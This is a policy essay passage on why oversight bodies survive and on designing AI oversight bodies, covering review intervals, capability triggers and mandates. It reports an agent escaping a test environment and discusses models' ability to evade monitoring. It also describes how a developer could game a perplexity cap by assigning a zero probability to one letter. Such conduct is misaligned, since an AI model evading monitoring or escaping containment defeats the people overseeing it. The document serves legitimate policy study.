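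Rose scored each guardian's formal powers out of 21, based on its tools, the stages of policymaking and branches of government it could reach, and the strength of its legal basis. The offices of Hungary's original commissioner (19) and Israel's commissioner (15) closed, while those of Hungary's deputy (13) and the Welsh commissioner (12) survive. The French council scored only 6. Its president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and nobody filled the posts again.

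Rose concludes that guardians last best when they are neither too strong nor too weak, and when they and the politicians depend on each other. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Malta's guardian and the British commission have the same low score, yet only one of them closed. Rose classes three of the eight guardians as strong, and two of those closed. Four of the eight closed overall, and if those four had been chosen at random, they would have included at least two of the strong ones half the time.

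The part about mutual dependence is even harder to check, because Rose did not score it but relied on descriptions of each case. The Welsh commissioner's position seems balanced, since the commissioner hires the office's own staff but needs approval for its budget every year. Israel's commissioner also worked independently and relied on parliament for money, but that office closed.

Rose's data are better evidence against some philosophers' claim that short-sighted politicians would never create a strong guardian. Israel and Hungary created the two strongest when growth was below average and unemployment above average, though keeping such an office seems to be harder than creating it.

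### How often American agencies end

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman concluded in 1976 that government agencies usually last a long time but are not immortal. Of the 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, only 27 had ended. But his data would not include any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

To avoid this bias, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including those that had since closed. By 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended, or 59 percent (the paper's figure of 62 percent seems to be a slip). An agency counted as ended if it closed completely or if its name, location and functions all changed. In most cases another agency took over the work.

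Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers an agency's yearly risk of ending, given that it has survived so far:

| Circumstance | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | About 67 percent higher |
| One party controls both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half as high |

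These effects add up over time. Suppose an agency with a 5 percent risk of ending each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Under a hostile president for the whole decade, that chance would fall to about 42 percent. If a statute instead halved the 5 percent risk, the chance would rise to about 78 percent. The yearly risk is highest when control of both branches passes from one party to the other, which more than triples it.

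Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies also last significantly longer if Congress has insulated them from the president, for example with fixed terms of office or an exemption from the White House's budget review. Some of these protections make an agency harder to close. Lewis argues that they also keep its policies near what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. The claim about policies is an assumption, since nobody can measure the policies of hundreds of agencies on one scale.

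These findings don't apply directly to the bodies in the first table. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, which have less money and fewer staff to defend. Statutes are also harder to repeal in the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president usually all have to agree, than in Britain or Hungary, where one majority is enough. And Congress may write statutes for the agencies it already likes, in which case those agencies may last because of that support rather than because of the statute.

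### What happens when an agency has an expiry date

A sunset clause should be the hardest test an agency faces. According to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. Results were mixed, and some states later repealed their laws.

Texas kept its law, which gives most agencies 12 years at a time. Before each expiry date, the agency evaluates itself, the staff of a 12-member commission review it and the commission holds a public hearing. The legislature then has to pass a bill if the agency is to continue. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) gives the totals since 1977:

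| Result | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 603 | 100 percent |
| Agencies and programmes abolished | 42 | 7 percent |
| Agencies and programmes consolidated | 54 | 9 percent |
| Continued | About 507 | 84 percent |

About five in six Texas sunset reviews leave the agency in place, usually with changes. Since 2001, the legislature has passed 80 percent of the changes to the law proposed by the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. In practice, sunset review mostly forces legislators to find time for reform. Nine of the 12 entities in the latest round were exempt from abolition, according to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025).

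American federal agencies mostly have no expiry date, yet they seem to have ended more often than Texas agencies, which have one. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in 6,477 years of agency life, or about 3.9 percent a year. At that rate, an agency has a 38 percent chance of ending within 12 years, compared with 16 percent at a Texas review. The comparison is rough, because Lewis included many small agencies that presidents had created without a statute, and Texas can also close agencies between reviews. Still, it suggests that an election won by an agency's opponents is a greater threat to it than an expiry date in its founding law.

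The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. This implies the commission has cost only about $65 million over 40 years. But the savings are the commission's own figures, and some are forecasts. Most of the $135 million it expects from the latest round depends on the prison system placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster. The $17 figure also excludes the time that agencies and legislators spend on reviews.

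Another drawback is that people try to add their own provisions to a bill that must pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which favours smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to make agencies bigger.

Research on the wider effects of sunset provisions is inconclusive. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all 50 states and found that sunset provisions reduce the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review do. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that sunset laws for agencies raised economic output per person by 27 to 60 percent over time. That estimate is far too large to be credible, since sunset review usually leaves the agency in place.

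The Texas Lottery Commission closed on 1 September 2025 because the legislature did not pass a bill to continue it past its expiry date. The lottery carried on because legislators had passed a separate bill that moved it to the state's licensing department. Without that bill, the lottery, which many Texans used, would have ended along with the agency that ran it badly.

### Four explanations

Each of the usual explanations for why bodies last fails for at least one of the seven organisations:

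| Explanation | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|
| Strong powers get a body abolished | National Infrastructure Commission |
| A statute protects it | Israel, Hungary |
| It lasts if others need its work routinely | Wales |
| A long planning horizon endangers it | CBO, OBR, Delta Programme |

A body's strength explains its fate less well than it appears to. It fits six of the seven cases only if "strong" means able to delay bills or go to court. CBO's place in the Senate's voting rules gives it considerable power by any ordinary standard, and the weak French and British bodies that Rose describes also closed. Whose work the power obstructs seems to matter more. Israel's commissioner slowed down the parliament that funded the office and chose its head, whereas CBO helps Congress pass bills and argue with the president. This fits Lewis's argument that agencies last when they stay close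 to the preferences of those who can close them.

A statute mainly protects a body against indifference, which was enough to end Britain's infrastructure commission because it had no statute. A statute offers little protection against a determined majority, even when the body is also in the constitution, as Hungary's commissioner was. A body can also last without a statute. None of Rose's six internal advisory bodies had one, and four survived, a higher rate than among the guardians.

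Routine need is the most convincing of the four. A body meets this test if some other procedure would stall without it. British and American budget-making relies on the OBR and CBO, and Dutch water authorities would lose the programme around which they plan their dikes. No comparable procedure depended on the bodies in Israel and Hungary or on the infrastructure commission. This reasoning risks being circular, since any office that has lasted 50 years looks indispensable. But the OBR had the job of producing official forecasts from the start, so its founders could have predicted this advantage.

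The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972. Like the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), it was established by statute and served members of Congress. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and closed the office the next year, but they kept CBO. Congress can pass a law without a technology report much more easily than it can pass a budget without estimates.

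The length of a body's planning horizon explains almost nothing about whether it survives. Israel's and Hungary's commissioners had no fixed horizon and did not last, while the bodies that look furthest ahead have survived. CBO, the OBR and the Delta Programme all combine long-range projections with work that somebody needs this year. The OBR produces both the 50-year debt projection and the forecast for the next Budget, so a chancellor who dislikes the projection still needs the office for the forecast. The infrastructure commission mainly produced a 30-year assessment once every parliament, and a minister could go for years without needing it.

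A fifth explanation, which experts often give, is support from several parties. It was the protection mentioned most often in Averchenkova and colleagues' seven interviews. Support at the start is clearly not enough, since the Israeli, Hungarian and British bodies all had it. Continuing support does protect a body, but that is close to saying that a body survives as long as nobody with a majority wants to close it.

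### Harmless survivors

Some bodies probably survive because they bother nobody. Malta's guardian once had so little money that its members stepped down, and the government then gave it more money and staff. Belgium's sustainable development council has existed since 1997 and issued 15 recommendations in 2022, on subjects such as pesticides and how easily people can repair products. The government must give reasons if it rejects one. Rose measured the formal powers of such bodies, not their influence, so the council may have lasted either because ministers value its advice or because they have learned to tolerate it.

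A body can sometimes oppose a major government project and survive. The Welsh future generations commissioner opposed a £1.4 billion motorway scheme, which the government dropped in 2019. Averchenkova and colleagues report that the first minister publicly called the Act instrumental in the decision. The commissioner's office still exists seven years later.

A harder problem for researchers is that a body can survive by making itself harmless. Lewis considers the possibility that agencies adjust their policies just enough to keep Congress from wanting to close them. An adviser can do the same by softening a report or choosing a safer subject. A commissioner who quietly drops a critical report may go on to serve a full term, and researchers will find no trace of the report. They can more easily study commissioners who fight and lose the office, because those fights leave a record of court cases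 and angry speeches.

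## Horizons and mandates for AI oversight bodies

Sea levels and pension costs change slowly enough that a public body can check its projections once a year and rarely miss much. AI changes faster, so legislators who choose dates for an AI oversight body need some idea of how much the technology can change between reviews.

### What a review interval can miss

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's task length is the length at which it completes half of the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

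The doubling time gives the growth over any period:

growth = 2^(months / doubling time)

Over one year, this is an increase by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time gives a factor of about 3. The table applies both rates to intervals in existing and proposed AI laws.

| Interval | Example | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
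| 3 months | Companies' reports to California on internal use | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | California's review of its definitions; the EU's review of its lists | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | Longest gap between threshold reviews in the FRONTIER Act | 100 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | Full evaluation of the EU AI Act | 10,000 times | 116 times |

These figures illustrate what a review can miss, but they do not forecast risk, because a model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The extrapolation also soon becomes meaningless. After four years at the faster rate, 27 hours would become about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work, which is too long for METR to time a person doing the task.

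Gregory Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that AI capability has no fixed unit like the degree for temperature, so a steep curve may partly reflect the choice of scale. METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

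The doubling time keeps changing too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It is now about 110 days. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The pace had not slowed by November, though it still could.

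Specialists have trouble forecasting AI progress even a few months ahead. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the length of tasks AI models can complete would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, compared with 5 for the previous leader, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought the forecast was much too low. METR's uncertainty range for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but it had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

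All this makes precise forecasts unreliable, but it barely affects the argument for short review intervals. Even at the slower rate, task length grows 11-fold in two years, so two years is a long time to leave a technical rule without review.

### Rapid change or slow diffusion?

People who agree on how fast AI has advanced recently can still disagree about what follows. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

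Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for when an AI would be worth more to a company than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the forecasts little.

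The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that an AI that outperforms a team of the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it now seems to have. All four revisions came within ten months, so a body that reviewed its forecasts every January would have missed them all until the following year.

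The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the assessment.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect its effects to take decades. In their view, after a method is invented, companies still have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Kapoor told reporters in November that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks was no surprise, according to Newsroom America.

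Both views could be partly right. The length of tasks AI can complete could grow tenfold a year while hospitals take 20 years to change how they work. But slow diffusion offers less protection against misuse, since one group of hackers can use a new model on the day it comes out. It also offers little protection against accidents inside an AI company, which happen before anyone else has the model. On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools, which is true if they get them in time.

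A legislature does not have to settle this argument before it chooses dates:

| Design choice | If AI transforms society within a few years | If AI spreads over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules written for 20 years | Out of date almost at once | Out of date before most effects arrive |
| Mandate that ends after seven years | Could end during a crisis | Ends too early |
| Mandate with no end date | Does little harm | Necessary |
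| Technical review every three months | Necessary | Costs some staff time |
| Incident reports within days | Necessary | Useful |

A permanent body with short review intervals works whether AI development slows down or speeds up. Reviewing too often also does less harm than reviewing too rarely. If development slows down, quarterly reviews waste a few weeks of staff time each year, but if it speeds up and the next review is three years away, the body will spend most of that time enforcing rules for models that nobody uses any more.

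### Matching dates to functions

An oversight body does several jobs that run at very different speeds, and a single horizon would suit only one of them. The following dates would be a reasonable starting point:

| Function | Date or interval |
|---|---|
| Incident response | First report within 24 hours if lives are in danger, otherwise 72 hours |
| Model evaluation | Up to 30 days before release or use in AI research, then every 3 months |
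| Threshold revision | Every 3 months, or sooner after a trigger |
| Rule review | Every year |
| Funding and appointments | Five-year budgets and nine-year terms of office |
| Long-range scenarios | 30 years ahead, revised every year |
| Decisions that cannot be undone | As far ahead as the evidence allows |

Incident response needs the shortest deadlines, and New York's 72 hours and California's 24 hours for immediate danger are sensible ones to copy. The oversight body also needs its own deadlines, because a 24-hour reporting rule achieves little if a report sent on Friday night sits unread until Monday. The body could be required to assign someone to each report on the same day and to tell other companies what they need to know within a week.

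Several people have proposed a waiting period for model evaluation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants companies to submit models up to 30 days before release (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI building the next AI, and Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only after a much longer wait, perhaps nine months after its training ends.

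The same formula gives a rough idea of what each delay means:

| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 days | 21 percent | 10 percent |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |

Two weeks gives testers time to find an obvious fault but causes little delay. Nine months would slow research considerably, which is what its supporters want, though companies in other countries might not wait. A 30-day limit seems a sensible default for an evaluator if it also covers models a company uses only internally. The body should then repeat its tests every three months because, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, a certificate issued on one date fails for systems that keep changing.

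Technical thresholds need quarterly revision because training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every six months, reviewing thresholds every three months with one month's notice would keep them within a factor of about 1.6 of the correct value.

Frequent rule changes could make it hard for companies to plan. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of different state laws is costly and confusing. A rule that changes every quarter could create a similar patchwork over time. Legislators can solve most of this problem by changing duties and thresholds on different schedules. The duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities could change only after the yearly review, with six months' notice. The threshold for which models must be tested could change quarterly, but by no more than a factor of ten in a year.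 A company would then know what it might have to do, even if it did not know exactly which of its models would qualify.

Funding and appointments should move slowly, since they protect the body from the people it may criticise. When members' terms end at evenly spaced dates, the share of seats that one government fills is simple to calculate:

share of seats filled = years in government / term of office

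A government that lasts four years appoints two thirds of a board whose members serve staggered six-year terms, but only four of nine members if they serve nine-year terms and one leaves each year. Members' technical knowledge may go out of date over nine years, so the board should hire specialists on short contracts to do the testing. Long terms also give only limited protection from political interference. Members of Hungary's first Fiscal Council had nine-year terms, but parliament took away their staff.

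Long-range scenarios are easy to neglect because nobody needs them this week. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, warns that one urgent discovery after another will shape much of AI policy and crowd out thought about where the technology is heading. A small separate team that managers could not reassign during an emergency would help. It should publish at least one scenario of rapid change, one of slow diffusion and one in which progress stalls, and say what the oversight body would regret in each. A 30-year horizon is long enough to include slow diffusion, but no rule should depend on what a scenario shows for year 30.

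For decisions that cannot be undone, however, the assessment should follow the peak-harm rule from Yucca Mountain and reach the time of greatest harm as far as the evidence allows. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall them once other people have made copies. Following the Dutch practice of keeping later options open, the company could first offer a very capable model only through its own servers, and publish the weights after six months without serious incidents.

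That delay would hurt researchers and small companies that rely on open models, so it should apply only to models that fail a test for specific dangers. For most models, waiting probably does more harm than publishing.

### Capability triggers against fixed dates

If nobody can predict the pace of AI, a law could tie duties to what models can do instead of to fixed dates. Open Philanthropy describes this as an if-then commitment, under which a developer must take certain steps if a model reaches a certain threshold. Such commitments suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress, because someone who expects slow progress expects the duty to start late or never. But they depend on accurate evaluations, and Open Philanthropy did not think evaluations were on track to fill that role.

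In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a trigger of this kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. After a model's first stage of training, testers show it a text and record the probability p that it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Then:

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

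Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting models to gain further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

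Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, broadened this into a plan for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair until someone answers those three questions, though Altman and Brockman did at least propose a measure.

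Prediction loss has two advantages. Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score close to full marks, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that even METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Prediction loss has held up better, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). It also picks up gains from more efficient training, which a compute threshold misses. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this makes it a better guide than compute alone.

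Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data but argued that loss was not enough on its own. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the three main problems.

Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

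Companies could also deliberately raise a model's perplexity without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. The company could then claim that its model was far from the limit. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would need access to the training methods and data to catch a subtler one.

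Kaplan's last concern is that limiting the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could carry a greater risk of bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honest companies would need a common way to measure how well their models predict text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, a model that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and one that divides it into 125 has 0.8. The second looks better only because it uses more tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily prepare a shared test.

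The evidence on how much a cap would achieve is thin. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open models with the same perplexity and found that their capabilities still improved about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods during the cap, then use them all at once when it ended. They still support a cap as a first step, as long as a third party judges compliance.

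Other triggers are also hard to define. Some proposals would pause AI that improves itself, and Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether this would cover a coding assistant that improves part of the training software. Companies can't comply with such a rule unless officials can tell them what it covers.

A trigger can therefore fail without anyone noticing, whereas a fixed date doesn't depend on what the companies do. The safest arrangement is to hold a review every three months, or earlier if any one of several measures crosses its limit. The measures could be those Kaplan suggests, which include a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

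Using several measures makes a real jump in capability harder to miss but increases false alarms. Suppose each of three independent measures has a 30 percent chance of missing a real jump and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter. All three would miss the jump only 2.7 percent of the time, but at least one would give a false alarm in 27 percent of quarters. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only starts a review, but far too high if it stops a company's work. So one measure should be enough to start a review, and a halt should require stronger evidence, such as two measures or a confirmed incident.

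Incidents are a crude trigger, but they are harder to manipulate than a score as long as employees can report them safely. According to Constantin, when an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI responded by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, including their training and testing.

### What the founding law should contain

Dates matter little if the body cannot see the models or if a minister can ignore it. A mandate needs at least these provisions:

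| Provision | What the law would say | Weakness it would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | No end date, and members stay until successors take office | Ministers closed Britain's infrastructure commission; Israel's post stayed empty |
| Access to models | A right to test covered models, including internal ones | American and British testing depends on companies' consent |
| Duty to respond | The government answers within 30 days, or 3 days in an emergency | The EU can leave its scientific panel's alerts unanswered |
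| Power to delay | Up to 30 days on the body's own authority | Advisers can only ask |
| Multi-year funding | Five years at a time, by formula | Wales's commissioner needs ministers' money to investigate them |
| Technical updates | The body can raise or lower thresholds | The FRONTIER Act would only let them rise |

An oversight body's access has to include the right to use what it learns. METR did not fully have that right at Anthropic, which said it made redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. A public body could address this legitimate concern by giving the full findings to a committee of legislators in private and publishing a shorter version.

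The power to delay raises the strongest democratic objection, since an unelected board could hold back a product worth billions. The same objection helped to end Israel's commission. A 30-day limit answers part of it, because a minister would then have to take responsibility for any extension, publish the reasons and defend them in court. Legislators should also decide how much risk is acceptable, as the American scientists who advised on Yucca Mountain recommended, and leave the board to judge whether a model exceeds that level.

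Oversight bodies should have options short of blocking a model completely. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. A body that could restrict one dangerous use, or limit a model to approved customers, would have less reason to take it away from everyone.

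Capture by industry is the hardest problem. A public body needs people who can test the most advanced models, and most of them work for the companies that build those models. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares letting companies pay their own evaluators to the practice before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took fees from the firms whose products they rated. It proposes that funding for writing safety standards come only from neutral sources, while companies pay for shared testing equipment.

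A levy set by law would be a simpler way to fund the whole body. If the companies it covers had combined annual revenue of $200 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $200 million a year, more than ten times the American testing institute's budget. No company could reduce its payment because it disliked a result. But a levy would not address the conflict of interest of staff who hope for a job in industry, so the law would also need to make senior evaluators wait before joining a company they had tested.

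A permanent body may also be a mistake. It could exaggerate risks to justify its budget, or keep enforcing tests that no longer measure anything. A sunset clause, the usual answer, would let a company escape oversight by blocking one renewal vote. Expiry dates work better on individual decisions, as with the FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders. An outside evaluation of the body every four years, followed by a compulsory debate in the legislature, would make failure visible. Legislators could then close the body by passing a law.

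None of these provisions makes a body secure. The survival of budget offices suggests it also needs regular work that others depend on. An AI body could run the tests that government departments require before they buy a model, or issue test results that several countries accept, so companies wouldn't have to repeat the tests in each one. Ministers and companies would then lose something if it closed.

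### How published designs compare

After the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of the US Congress from January, according to Parekh, so some of the American proposals may soon get a serious hearing. They differ mainly in who would do the checking:

| Design | Who would oversee companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A self-regulatory organisation under a federal agency | Industry funding |
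| New expert agency | Officials with powers from Congress | Takes time to build |
| Congressional commission | Nobody, because it would only advise | No power to act |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Not specified | No penalty |
| Limits on computing power or risk | Outside auditors | Difficult to enforce |

Hassabis proposes a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would join voluntarily at first, and participation would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Such a body could start quickly, and FINRA's public governors outnumber those from industry. But the voluntary stage might never end, so the law should set a date for participation to become compulsory, perhaps one year after the body opens.

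Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They compare existing technology policy to badly maintained software, in which each quick fix makes the next one harder. Their agency would probably be the most durable of these designs, but it might need two years to hire staff and write rules, so another arrangement would be needed until then.

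A commission could help Congress decide what to build. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points to the commissions that rethought American security after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission on the attacks took about 20 months to report. At the current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost 50-fold in that period, so an AI commission should have six months at most. Baird also wants some steps taken without waiting for the commission, including placing independent reviewers inside companies.

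Lifland and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*. They would start with a temporary pause, then require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The percentages are only examples, but auditors could check shares like these more easily than a claim that a model is safe.

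Their preferred final stage is a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce. One of their examples is a less than 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99^12), so the time period matters as much as the number. They acknowledge that risk estimates of this kind are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

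The most practical order would be to first give an existing testing institute legal access and the power to impose short delays, then build a full agency around it. This would put experienced evaluators to work at once and avoid closing one body before its replacement could do the job.

### Yearly reports on a fast-moving subject

Internationally, governments have mostly settled on a yearly cycle. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve for three years. It must produce one summary report a year, which can inform policy but not recommend specific policies. The reports feed into a yearly meeting of governments.

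The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, started on much the same schedule. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's measurements a key reference for the report. At the current doubling time, task length grows about 12-fold in the 13 months between editions. The writers published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, explaining that the field moves too quickly for one report a year.

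A full report still takes about a year, because dozens of experts have to read the evidence and agree on what it shows. Such a report is useful for long-range scenarios and the yearly review of rules, but is a poor basis for thresholds. The UN panel could also publish a short set of figures every three months without waiting for its members to agree on a full text.

It could also help to choose the tests behind capability triggers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments in Europe and Asia may not accept results from an American body that American companies pay for. A trigger that each country measures differently would be easy to avoid.
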